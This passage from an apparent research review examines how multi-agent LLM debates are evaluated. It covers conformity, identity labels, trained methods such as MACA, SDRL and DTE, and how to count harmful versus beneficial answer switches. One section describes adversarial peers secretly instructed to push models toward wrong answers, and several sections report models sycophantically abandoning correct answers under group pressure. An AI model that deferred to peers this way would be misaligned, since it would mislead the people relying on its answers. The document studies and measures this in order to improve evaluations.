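In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates on hard maths and exam questions, each among ten copies of the same model. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst cases, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time and lost 70.0% of their right answers. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having agents reconsider alone, and accuracy was equal or lower.

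The 85.5% probably overstates peer influence. The most common answer among ten copies is also the one each copy is most likely to give when asked again, so some agents would have moved to it anyway. Bertalanič and Fortuna included a control in which agents reconsidered alone and another in which they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The second control is a useful addition to the no-peer control because it keeps the extra text but removes anything relevant to the question.

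Different models can share errors too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had 16 small models judge whether another model's solution to a problem was correct. The best jury of three, drawn from the five best judges, reached 89.61% by majority vote, while the best single judge reached 89.55%. They explain this with a formula for the variance of a panel's error. For K voters with an error rate of ε and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is proportional to

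ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K.

Ten voters with uncorrelated errors cut the variance by 90%, but with a correlation of 0.8 they cut it by only 18%, about as much as 1.2 independent voters would. Before treating a group as diverse, an evaluator should therefore check how often its members get the same questions wrong.

### Crossing listeners with speakers

To separate changes in how the model responds to messages from changes in the messages it writes, the evaluator has both checkpoints write two messages about each question, one arguing for the right answer and one for a fixed wrong answer. Each checkpoint then reads both sets of messages. The harmful switch rates below are invented.

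| Listener | Messages from the old checkpoint | Messages from the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 30% | 18% |
| New checkpoint | 28% | 16% |

Harmful switches would fall from 30% in a debate among old copies to 16% in a debate among new copies. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the speakers, which now make a weaker case for wrong answers. The old listener's rate falls by 12 points when it reads the new messages instead of the old ones, while the new listener's rate is only two points lower than the old listener's on either set of messages.

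The two effects may not add up. If the bottom right cell were 8%, the new listener would be misled 10 points less often than the old one when new copies speak, but only two points less often when old copies speak. In that case it would probably have learned something about how its own copies argue. The evaluator also needs a matching table for receptivity, since speakers that have become less persuasive may also fail to convince listeners of correct answers.

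Assigning the answers matters because trained speakers are usually also right more often. To measure the full effect of changing the speakers, the evaluator can repeat the test with each checkpoint's own answers, but should then record how many peers were right in each cell. In a live debate, the closest equivalent is to replace one agent at a time with the new checkpoint and leave the rest of the group unchanged.

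#### Stronger, weaker and unrelated peers

Both listeners should then read messages from a stronger model, a weaker model and a model from an unrelated family. Assigning each of these models an answer to argue for tests whether the listener can reject a well-written argument for a wrong answer and accept a clumsy argument for a right one.

When peers give their own answers, the result depends heavily on their ability. Suppose a listener is right 60% of the time alone, a stronger peer 85% and a weaker peer 40%. Always adopting the peer's answer gives 85% accuracy with the stronger peer and 40% with the weaker one, while never adopting it gives 60% with both. Testing only with the stronger peer therefore rewards compliance, and testing only with the weaker peer rewards stubbornness. To do well with both, a listener has to be selective about which answers it adopts, unless a label identifies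 the stronger peer.

#### Speaking order and the number of right peers

Speaking order can decide the outcome, as it did when Llama-3.1-70B discussed questions with the 8B model. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of adversaries in groups of ten, reshuffles the order every round but uses the same shuffles in every conversation, so adversaries speak at the same points whichever model is being tested. But the adversaries always come from the start of a fixed list of characters, so a lone adversary is always Alice the historian. Rotating the role among the characters would keep any effect of her name or profession from being mistaken for an effect of her arguments.

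The evaluator should keep the group size fixed and vary the number of correct peers from none to all. Results for each number should be reported separately, because a single correct peer helped GPT-4o far less than a correct majority did.

### What happened in mixed groups

Wynn and colleagues ran debates in every possible group of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 100 questions from each of three tests, held two rounds of debate, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on common-sense questions, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on grade-school maths. Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate in the seven mixed groups.

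| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
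| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 cases. The group outscored its strongest member working alone only once, when two GPTs and a Llama scored 94.6% on maths against 93.2% for GPT alone. That difference is well within the margin of error, as are many of the smaller changes in the table.

Agents that had kept their right answers in the first round were more likely to abandon them in the second. Harmful switches were most frequent when no peer agreed with the agent. Wynn and colleagues counted switches but didn't calculate separate rates for right and wrong answers, so harmful switches may have been more common partly because GPT-4o-mini had more right answers to change. They also had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone.

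Their correctness-payoff prompt was based on a finding from political science that paying survey respondents for right answers reduces partisan bias. The prompt failed to reduce harmful switches, regardless of how many peers agreed with the agent. This is not very surprising, because an agent that thinks its peers are probably right maximises its expected payoff by following them, and the prompt gives it no new way to tell when they are wrong.

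Laddha and colleagues also tested debate among their judges. Three agents each gave a verdict, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, stopping if they agreed. In a debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B, peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed. The group scored 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% of one copy judging alone. Laddha and colleagues don't report how often a correct agent persuaded wrong ones, so the 35–40% could come from a model that follows anyone or from one that is also good at accepting corrections.

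Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.52% together, which was worse than Qwen3-4B (87.81%) or Qwen3-1.7B (85.96%) scored alone. Adding different models to a debate does not by itself provide useful corrections.

### Labels that pass for judgement

Prompts in mixed groups often identify the speaker to each agent. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested how such labels affect 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, from line judgements like Asch's to logical deduction. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the models had to answer without writing their reasoning. With no labels, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. The table shows how often they switched when labels placed the peers in the model's own group or in another one.

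| Labels | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Assigning the peers to a different colour group from the model's cut conformity by two thirds, even though the colours meant nothing. An evaluator who tested the old checkpoint with unlabelled peers and the new one with peers from "Group Green" could therefore see harmful switches fall from 13.3% to 4.2% even if the training had no effect. Soffer and colleagues stress that the models conform less because they discount outsiders, not because they check facts. The majority in their study was always wrong, so they couldn't measure how often the models would reject right answers from outsiders, but the models would presumably discount those too.

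Labels also affect the results of tests that vary the number of correct peers. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding one correct peer from the same group left conformity almost unchanged, at 16.4%, while adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. Describing the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing it as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers and removed most of the effects of group labels, so a test that asks for answers without reasoning may exaggerate those effects.

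#### Conformity and obstinacy

A more basic label marks which answer is an agent's own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effect of this label in debates where each agent saw responses from one peer. They define conformity as the share of disagreements in which an agent switches to its peer's previous answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own, regardless of which answer is correct.

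In their model of debate, an agent holds a certain amount of belief in each possible answer, and every answer it reads adds to that belief. Its own answer adds a weight w(self) and the peer's adds w(peer). The gap between the two measures is then

conformity − obstinacy = [b(peer) − b(self) + w(peer) − w(self)] ÷ B,

where b(peer) and b(self) are the agent's prior beliefs in the two answers and B is its total belief after the update. The weights differ only if the agent treats an answer differently because of who gave it. Choi and colleagues removed that difference by deleting the labels and putting the two answers in random order.

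On medical questions from MMLU, removing the labels reduced the gap between Qwen2.5-32B's conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 (0.800 and 0.192) to 0.024 (0.512 and 0.488). The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

However, a model can have a gap near zero without having good judgement. When two copies disagree and each sees both answers unlabelled, they receive essentially the same prompt. If they choose the same answer, one counts as conforming and the other as obstinate. The gap therefore averages zero both for a model that chooses at random and for one that always chooses correctly.

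Measuring switches separately by direction is more informative. In the same example, hiding the labels reduced the harmful switch rate by 64.3% and receptivity by 14.9%, both relative to their starting values. The gap between receptivity and the harmful switch rate therefore grew, unless receptivity started more than four times as high as the harmful switch rate. Such a high ratio is very unlikely for an agent that followed its peer in 80% of disagreements, so hiding the labels almost certainly made the agent more selective.

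#### When to hide the labels

Hiding the labels that show whose answer is whose can help to separate a model's judgement from its reluctance to switch. If a model picks the right answer from an unlabelled pair 70% of the time, it will keep its own right answers and accept a peer's right answers at the same rate, since it doesn't know whose they are. If training makes the model better at choosing between unlabelled answers, its judgement has improved. If its switch rates change only when the labels are visible, training has changed how it treats its own answers compared with its peers'.

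This works best when both answers come from the same model and have the same format, because an agent may recognise its own style even without a label. The evaluator must also leave the agent's first answer out of the earlier conversation, where its position would identify it.

Evaluators should hide names and group labels by default when comparing checkpoints. If the deployed system will show names, they should also test with labels, attaching each label equally often to right and wrong answers so that the model can't succeed by learning which names to trust.

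Hiding labels can remove useful information, such as which agent is a specialist. Choi and colleagues looked for this loss by giving one agent the persona of a doctor and another that of a general assistant. Removing the labels reduced agents' conformity to each by a third. But both personas were right about 80% of the time, so removing the labels hid little difference in expertise. The loss could be larger with a peer that actually knows more.

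Choi and colleagues found that visible labels had a larger effect in the second round of a debate than in the first. They write that the effect can compound as the number of peers grows, but in their experiment it was smaller with four disagreeing peers than with one. Results from a test with one peer and one round are therefore a poor guide to a longer debate in a larger group.

### Adversarial peers with honest counterparts

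An adversarial peer is a peer that the evaluator instructs or scripts to move the model to a wrong answer. Each adversary needs an honest counterpart that behaves the same way but supports the right answer to a question the model first got wrong, so that the test also penalises blanket distrust.

| Form | Adversarial peer | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Lone dissenter | One peer gives a wrong answer while the others share the model's right answer | One peer gives the right answer while the others share the model's wrong answer |
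| Unanimous group | All peers give the same wrong answer | All peers give the right answer |
| Plausible argument | A peer argues for a wrong answer | A peer argues for the right answer, with the same instructions and length limit |
| Trusted peer | A peer is right on several earlier questions, then wrong | A peer has the same record, then is right again |

The evaluator reports resistance to the adversary, receptivity to its counterpart, and J for each row.

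*Believed but Not Said* compares an agent facing one adversary alone with an agent facing one adversary in a group of ten. The group made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B ended on the false answer 37.4 points more often when it was alone with the adversary (95% interval 15.2 to 57.0), while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did worse in the group. These results rest on only 10 questions from each of three datasets. The adversary also wrote half of the messages in the pair but only a tenth in the group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of honest peers' support from that of the adversary's smaller share of the conversation.

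For the unanimous group, Hussain and Nielbo have already used this pairing.

When adversarial peers make plausible arguments, the benign peers they are compared with need matching instructions. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tests an agent that reads five peers' opinions in random order and makes the final decision. Adversarial peers had secret instructions to choose a wrong answer and write a plausible rationale for it, while benign peers received only the question and its options. The attack is realistic, but the benign peers are not a proper match because they can be wrong by mistake and are not trying to persuade anyone. A model could learn to reject any message that sounds like advocacy, and in this comparison that would look like good judgement.

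The trusted peer is harder to score because relying on a good record is often sensible. KAIROS includes a history of earlier rounds, but it varies how often peers agreed with the model rather than how often they were right. If the peer's record is identical in both conditions, the model can use only the last message to judge whether to switch. It is reasonable for the model to resist a trusted peer somewhat less than a stranger, but accepting whatever the trusted peer writes is a problem and would bring J close to zero.

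#### A trained model that rejected honest peers

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), which studies false memories that spread through a group of agents, is a rare test of trained models against both misleading and correct groups. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of resisting a misleading group and of cooperating with a correct one. Before training, a misleading group turned 99.5% of Llama 3's right answers into wrong ones. Training on resistance reduced this to 18.2%.

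In the next test, all the other agents gave the correct account. The model trained only to resist changed 38.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, a higher rate than before training. The model trained on cooperative examples did so for 0.8% of its right answers.

The researchers conclude that resistance training made the model ignore other agents' answers unconditionally. But a model that ignored its peers would have kept its right answers, and this one abandoned them when all its peers agreed with it. That looks more like Willis and Hollander's contrarian. The model may also have become generally unstable, which a control without peers would reveal.

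The test with honest peers can't detect stubbornness because it counts only questions that the model first got right. A smaller set of these cases is still worth including because they detect contrariness.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, and Abbasloo and Cheng, also tested trained models with arguments for both right and wrong answers, but mainly from one challenger at a time. Their results don't show how the same models would respond to a unanimous group or to a peer they had come to trust.

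### Group accuracy beside the individual rates

Individual switch rates do not determine what a group decides, because a single harmful switch may or may not change the majority vote. If one agent is right and two agree on a wrong answer, the vote is already wrong, so persuading the right agent to join them does not immediately change the group's decision. If two agents are right and one of them switches to the third agent's wrong answer, the vote changes from right to wrong.

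The rule for ties can matter just as much. When GPT-4o-mini worked with two Mistrals on grade-school maths, a majority could be correct only if at least one Mistral was. Judging by Mistral's accuracy alone, this could happen on at most 68% of questions, yet the vote before debate scored 90.2%. The rest presumably came from questions without a majority, where the program chose GPT-4o-mini's answer. If the two Mistrals settled on the same wrong answer during debate, they would outvote GPT-4o-mini even if it never changed its answer. An evaluator should fix the tie rule in advance and report how many votes it decided.

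The accuracy of the final vote is easier to interpret beside four other figures:

- the accuracy of the strongest member alone;
- the accuracy of a vote on the first answers;
- the accuracy of a vote after each agent reconsiders alone;
- the share of questions on which at least one agent gave the right answer.

The last figure measures how much knowledge the group failed to use. Bertalanič and Fortuna found gaps of up to 32.3 percentage points between that share and the accuracy of the vote. Evaluators should break down all five figures by how many agents were right at the start, since Hu found that groups starting mostly wrong tend to settle on wrong answers.

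As with Model B, a rise in accuracy after training does not rule out stubbornness. But if no agent in a group ever changes its answer, the group cannot do better than a vote on its first answers. If the trained group beats both that vote and the vote after agents reconsider alone, its members are probably still learning from each other.

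## What studies of debate and consensus training report about answer switches

Studies of debate training usually report how accurate the group became, but seldom which answers changed. Judging whether training made a model better at deciding when to switch, or only less likely to switch, requires knowing whether the researchers counted harmful and beneficial switches separately, accounted for improvement in first answers, measured how often answers change without peers, and tested the model with unfamiliar peers. Studies of three recent methods differ widely on all four points. The methods also reward different things, so they should produce different kinds of switches.

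### Rewards for agreement and rewards for correctness

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), which rewards agreement. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's replies and answer again. MACA uses no answer key. It labels the final replies that give the majority's answer as preferred and the rest as rejected, then trains the model on these labels, with the peers' earlier replies in the prompt. It works best with DPO or with KTO, a similar algorithm that doesn't need paired replies.

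An example debate in the MACA paper shows how its training can favor a wrong answer. A couple's flight leaves at 8 pm, they should check in two hours early, and the journey takes an hour, so they must leave home by 5 pm. The three agents first answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. After reading the other replies, the first agent makes a lateral switch, from one wrong answer to a worse one, 9 pm. The third keeps 5 pm and explains that its peers added the travel time instead of subtracting it. MACA's rule marks the two replies that give 9 pm as preferred and the only correct reply as rejected.

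Over 742 problems, Samanta and colleagues found that 68.0% of majority replies and 28.1% of minority replies were correct. When a minority reply is correct, the majority must be wrong, so for more than a quarter of the rejected replies, the label favored a wrong answer over a correct one. The labels are still right often enough to raise accuracy. But an outnumbered agent with the right answer is penalized for keeping it and not for switching to the majority's answer, because a unanimous group has no minority to reject. One would expect this reward to raise receptivity and lower resistance to a wrong majority.

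*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), which rewards correct answers. The model first answers a question eight times. The program picks two of the replies, presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's, and asks the model to examine where they conflict, then switch or defend its answer. Every first answer and every answer after the staged debate earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

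In the more successful version of SDRL, the two replies represent the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order. If one of them is right, it is equally likely to be shown as the model's own answer or as the peer's. The training therefore has about as many cases that call for keeping an answer as for changing it, so a general tendency to do either earns no extra reward. In the signal-detection terms used earlier, half of the contradicting peers are wrong, so the best threshold is neutral.

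Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, use debates only to produce labels. Several agents debate until they agree or run out of rounds, and the program records their final answer. GRPO then trains one model to answer the original question by itself, with the reward

r = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the group's) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right) + 0.5 × exp(−length ÷ 120),

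where length is measured in tokens. The model sees nothing of its peers while it learns, so Debate, Train, Evolve (DTE) resembles the peer-free training in KAIROS, with the group's answer in place of an answer key.

### Was the added agreement correct?

MACA's most striking result on agreement comes from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, tested on grade-school maths. All three agents ended on the same answer for 13.4% of the questions before training and 43.4% after. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence of "genuine consensus", but they don't report how many of the unanimous answers were right.

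The trained agents were already unanimous on 27.2% of the questions in the first round, before they had seen each other's replies. Discussion raised that share by about 16 percentage points.

The published figures do put a lower limit on how much of the agreement was correct. After training, the three agents all agreed on 43.4% of the questions, all disagreed on 19.8%, and gave no readable answer on 0.6%. That leaves 36.2% with two agents against one. The average agent was right 54.7% of the time after discussion. On a question that split two to one, at most two of the three agents can be right, and on a question where all three disagree, at most one can. Those questions can therefore supply at most

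36.2 × ⅔ + 19.8 × ⅓ = 30.7 points

of the average accuracy. The other 24.0 points must come from questions on which all three agents were right. Before training, that share was at most 13.4%, so correct unanimity rose by at least 10.6 points, or about a third of the 30-point increase in agreement.

The remaining two thirds could be correct, incorrect or a mixture. The calculation also assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same trained model, which is likely because both come from DPO with peer replies on the same questions. Counting the unanimous right and unanimous wrong answers before and after training would show the actual split.

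More agreement also reduces what a group gains from voting. In MACA's results for four models on two sets of maths problems, a majority vote after discussion beat the average agent by 13.0 points before training and by only 4.0 points after it. The agents had improved individually, but voting added less because they now tended to give the same answers. Part of this loss is harmless, because the untrained models often reached the length limit before finishing a reply, and a vote could filter out those failures.

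### What accuracy before and after discussion can show

Samanta and colleagues report the average agent's accuracy before and after discussion, which gives the net effect of its answer switches. They also trained a version on the same debate labels but without the peers' replies in the prompt, which serves as a control for the effect of seeing peers during training. The table shows how much discussion changed the average agent's accuracy, in percentage points.

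| Model and test | Untrained | Trained without peers' replies | Trained with peers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, competition maths | +13.8 | +14.8 | +15.3 |
| Qwen 2B, grade-school maths | +12.1 | +6.0 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3B, competition maths | −3.6 | +0.9 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3B, grade-school maths | −8.1 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Phi 4B, competition maths | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| Phi 4B, grade-school maths | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
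| Llama 8B, competition maths | −0.4 | +1.6 | +11.4 |
| Llama 8B, grade-school maths | −1.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 |

On average, discussion added 1.7 points before training, 3.4 after training without peers' replies and 6.2 after training with them. The version trained with peers' replies gained more from discussion in seven of the eight rows. These gains are decent evidence that MACA did more than improve first answers. They are also hard to explain by simple stubbornness, since a model that ignored its peers would show changes near zero unless it often corrected itself.

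The size of the advantage is uncertain. In separate results on repeated training, one round of MACA gave an average gain from discussion of 9.1 points, not 6.2. The 2.8-point gap between the two kinds of training is not very reliable if two sets of results for one round can differ by three points. In the repeated runs, the gain was 9.2 points after both the second and third rounds, so the models learned whatever they did about discussion in the first round.

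None of this separates resistance from receptivity. Llama 8B, trained with peers' replies, was right on 46.4% of the competition problems before discussion and 57.8% after it. By the accuracy identity, it could have kept every right answer and corrected 21% of the wrong ones, or kept 80% and corrected 39%. The model would be much more easily swayed in the second case. If the share of right answers that the agents kept were known, the share of wrong answers they corrected could be calculated from it.

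The 256-token limit on replies makes even the net change hard to interpret. An unfinished reply counts as wrong, so an agent that is cut off in the first round and finishes correctly in the second appears to have corrected a mistake. This could easily account for much of the untrained Qwen's gain of 12 to 14 points. A second attempt without peers would have measured this effect.

### SDRL's switches in both directions

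Liu and colleagues offer a reason for training a model's own criticism instead of its agreement with others. They start from the model of debate used by Choi and colleagues, in which every answer an agent reads adds to its belief in that answer. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, reading them doesn't change the agent's expected belief in the right answer, because harmful and beneficial movements cancel out. Liu and colleagues add a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read. Its expected belief in the right answer then moves from p to

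p + δ ÷ (S + C).

Here S is the agent's total belief before the round, and C is the belief that the round adds. The critique advantage, δ, is how much more of the critique's support goes to the right answer than p alone would predict. An agent that only counts how many agents gave each answer has a δ of zero. Since S grows every round, the same advantage brings smaller gains each time, which fits the common finding that debate helps early or not at all.

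The comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, with a reward for correct answers but no staged debates. The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of competition maths problems. The votes are among five copies of the model, before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Training | One answer alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
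|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

SDRL also improved first answers and involved more training, either of which could explain its better debate results. To control for the extra training, Liu and colleagues stopped a Qwen3-4B run after 125 steps instead of 200, so that it used fewer resources than the comparison model. Its vote scored 51.8% before debate, against 52.8% for the comparison model, and 55.8% after debate, against 52.9%. Neither better first answers nor extra training can explain this run's higher score after debate.

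For Qwen3-4B, the paper also reports the percentage of switches in each direction. These percentages are almost certainly shares of all answers, though the paper doesn't say so. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, five agents give 200 answers, and all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 200. The percentages for the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fit 150 answers in the same way. Dividing the percentages by the model's accuracy when answering alone, or by its error rate, therefore gives estimates of resistance and receptivity.

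| Test | Training | Harmful switches | Beneficial switches | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Correctness only | 7.5% | 5.8% | 91% | 34% |
| MATH500 | SDRL | 4.9% | 6.1% | 94% | 34% |
| AMC 2023 | Correctness only | 3.5% | 8.5% | 95% | 30% |
| AMC 2023 | SDRL | 1.5% | 14.5% | 98% | 56% |
| AIME 2024 | Correctness only | 1.3% | 4.7% | 95% | 6% |
| AIME 2024 | SDRL | 0.7% | 10.7% | 97% | 15% |
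| AIME 2025 | Correctness only | 0.7% | 2.0% | 97% | 3% |
| AIME 2025 | SDRL | 1.5% | 6.2% | 94% | 8% |

By these estimates, SDRL did not make the model stubborn. Receptivity was unchanged on MATH500 and higher on the other three tests, and resistance rose on every test except AIME 2025. The MATH500 result matches Model A's pattern of fewer harmful switches with no loss of corrections.

These estimates are rough because the solo accuracies come from a separate test, so the starting points in the debates may differ by a few points. The small tests also involve very few switches. On AMC 2023, harmful switches fell from seven answers to three, and beneficial ones rose from 17 to 29. The 26-point rise in receptivity would have a margin of error of about 18 points even if every answer were independent, and answers from five agents to the same 40 questions are far from independent. The AIME 2025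 figures for SDRL do not correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so some answers may be missing. The MATH500 estimates deserve the most weight because they are based on 2,500 answers.

Both rates also cover questions where no peer was right, which is probably why receptivity is so low on the AIME tests.

The bigger gap is the lack of a control in which the model answers a second time without seeing its peers' answers. SDRL gives the model thousands of second attempts at problems, and this practice may help it find more of its own mistakes, with or without peers. Liu and colleagues report that beneficial switches exceeded harmful ones by 7.2 points on average after SDRL, against 2.0 points for the comparison model. They use δ for this net figure too, but it measures the whole effect of a second round, not the effect of the agents' critique of their peers. They also asked a language model to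 grade the agents' written criticism, and the average score rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9. These grades add only a little evidence, because written justifications were poor predictors of good switches in Hu's study.

### Shorter messages and unfamiliar peers

In all these group tests, training changed both the speakers and the listeners. The length of the speakers' messages may affect which answers agents adopt. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that when two answers disagreed, agents preferred the longer explanation even if its logic was weak. Liu and colleagues found that wrong first replies on MATH500 averaged 7,121 tokens, while right ones averaged 2,227. In a debate they print, agents must simplify an expression, and the correct answer is 2k + 2. Some agents also ask themselves for the coefficient of k and answer "2". After debate, more agents give the wrong answer, with longer reasoning.

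Liu and colleagues suspect that long, wrong arguments dominate what the agents read, though a model may simply write more when it can't solve the problem. Training often changes reply length. MACA's trained models wrote replies 22–36% shorter than before when they had no token limit, and DTE rewards brevity directly. If longer replies are more persuasive, training could reduce harmful switches by shortening wrong arguments, without changing how models respond to the arguments they read. To tell whether the speakers or the listeners changed, a test must pair listeners from before and after training with speakers from before and after training.

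MACA's group tests used copies of the trained model. SDRL's tests differed somewhat more from its training, with four peers in each debate instead of one and a differently worded prompt. Debating lowered the SDRL-trained Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score by 1.1 points with the usual debate prompt and by 7.4 points with a prompt that asked agents to reflect. With the reflection prompt, the comparison model's score fell by 13.5 points.

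Liu and colleagues also tested mixed groups. Debate raised the accuracy of three copies of Qwen3-4B and two of Qwen2.5-3B by 2.5 points when none had SDRL and by 5.0 points when all did. Here too, the training changed speakers and listeners together. When three SDRL-trained copies of Qwen3-4B debated with two copies that had only correctness training, the gain was 2.9 points, so the advantage may be smaller when partners lack the same training. These results cover only the group's accuracy. A more informative test would pair three SDRL-trained copies of Qwen3-4B with two untrained partners from another family and count switches only for the trained copies.

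There is some evidence of transfer to new subjects. Training on maths with SDRL changed the average effect of debate on four sets of common-sense, medical and preference questions from −1.2 points to +0.2. The improvement is small, and this result also lacks a breakdown by the direction of answer switches.

### A fall in sycophancy that came from a prompt

Srivastava and colleagues report that the sycophancy rate on GSM-Plus, a harder set of word problems, fell from 0.28 to 0.13 with a new debate prompt. This comparison is between two prompts, so it does not measure the effect of training. Under the new prompt, agents are told to look for errors in their own and others' solutions, and they may change an answer only if they add at least one new reasoning step.

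The sycophancy rate counts agents that switch to a peer's wrong answer "without adding new reasoning", so an agent that makes the same switch but adds a step, even a poor one, is not counted. Some of the fall in the rate may therefore come from agents adding reasoning to harmful switches they still make. The new prompt did raise the accuracy of three-agent debates on GSM-Plus by 3.7 points on average, so it seems to have helped, but the sycophancy rate can't show how much. The rate also leaves out corrections, which Srivastava and colleagues tracked separately, so a prompt that stopped all switching would score zero, the best possible result.

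DTE's main results are for trained models answering alone. Training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points across six models, and the trained models slightly outscored three-agent debates among the originals. Such gains change switch counts even if resistance and receptivity stay the same, because the model starts with more correct answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to fix. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.2%, which by itself would produce 19% more harmful switches and 24% fewer beneficial ones.

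Judging DTE's effect on switching would require running the trained and original models in debates with the same prompt and peers, and counting switches in both directions. Since the model saw no peers in training, any change in its switch rates most likely comes from knowing more. But a reward for matching the group's answer might also teach it to favour popular answers, which are often the ones its copies will defend.

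### Learning which peers to trust

A model can also be selective about whose answers it adopts by remembering which peers have been right before. Epistemic Context Learning, a training method from January 2026, aims to teach this skill. It is useful and often more realistic than catching an expert's mistake, but the tests described so far can overrate or underrate it.

Suppose half the peers in a test have a good record and half have a poor one. When they contradict the model, the peers with a good record are right 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time. A model that always follows the peers with a good record and never follows the others will accept 80% of right answers and reject 80% of wrong ones. Its J is 0.6, even though it doesn't use any of the peers' arguments. As in the trusted-peer test, its J falls to zero if every peer has the same good record.

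Both results are valid, but they measure different things. An evaluator should run the test once with peer records that predict who is right and once with records that don't. If the model improves only in the first test, it has learned to use records. Improvement in both suggests that it also judges answers better. A third test could have a peer with a good record start to make mistakes, which would show how quickly the model revises its trust. The model has little reason to revise its trust without feedback on who was right, so the evaluator should decide in advance whether to provide that feedback.

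### The studies compared

The table compares the three methods with KAIROS and persuasion-balanced training. The last column gives the result that would most help determine whether the training improved the model's judgement of its peers.

| Study | Switches counted | Allowance for accuracy | No-peer control | New peers | Most useful missing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL (Liu and colleagues) | Both directions, for one model | Comparison model trained for correctness alone, questions not matched | None | Mostly copies, with some mixed groups scored on accuracy | Switches in both directions when agents reconsider alone |
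| MACA (Samanta and colleagues) | Net change only | First-round accuracy, and a version trained without peers' replies | None | Copies of the trained model | Share of right answers that agents kept |
| DTE (Srivastava and colleagues) | Corrections and some harmful switches, to compare prompts | Accuracy alone, before and after training | None in the comparison of prompts | Main results test the trained model alone | The trained model's switches in both directions, under the original model's conditions |
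| KAIROS | Both directions, but with right and wrong peers pooled | Versions trained without peers | Solo accuracy only | Scripts rebuilt for each checkpoint | Both rates with identical peer messages |
| Persuasion-balanced training | Both directions | Accuracy alone, reported separately | None in the mixed-pair test | Same two persuaders, then new ones in a later re-test | Both rates on trivia with new persuaders |
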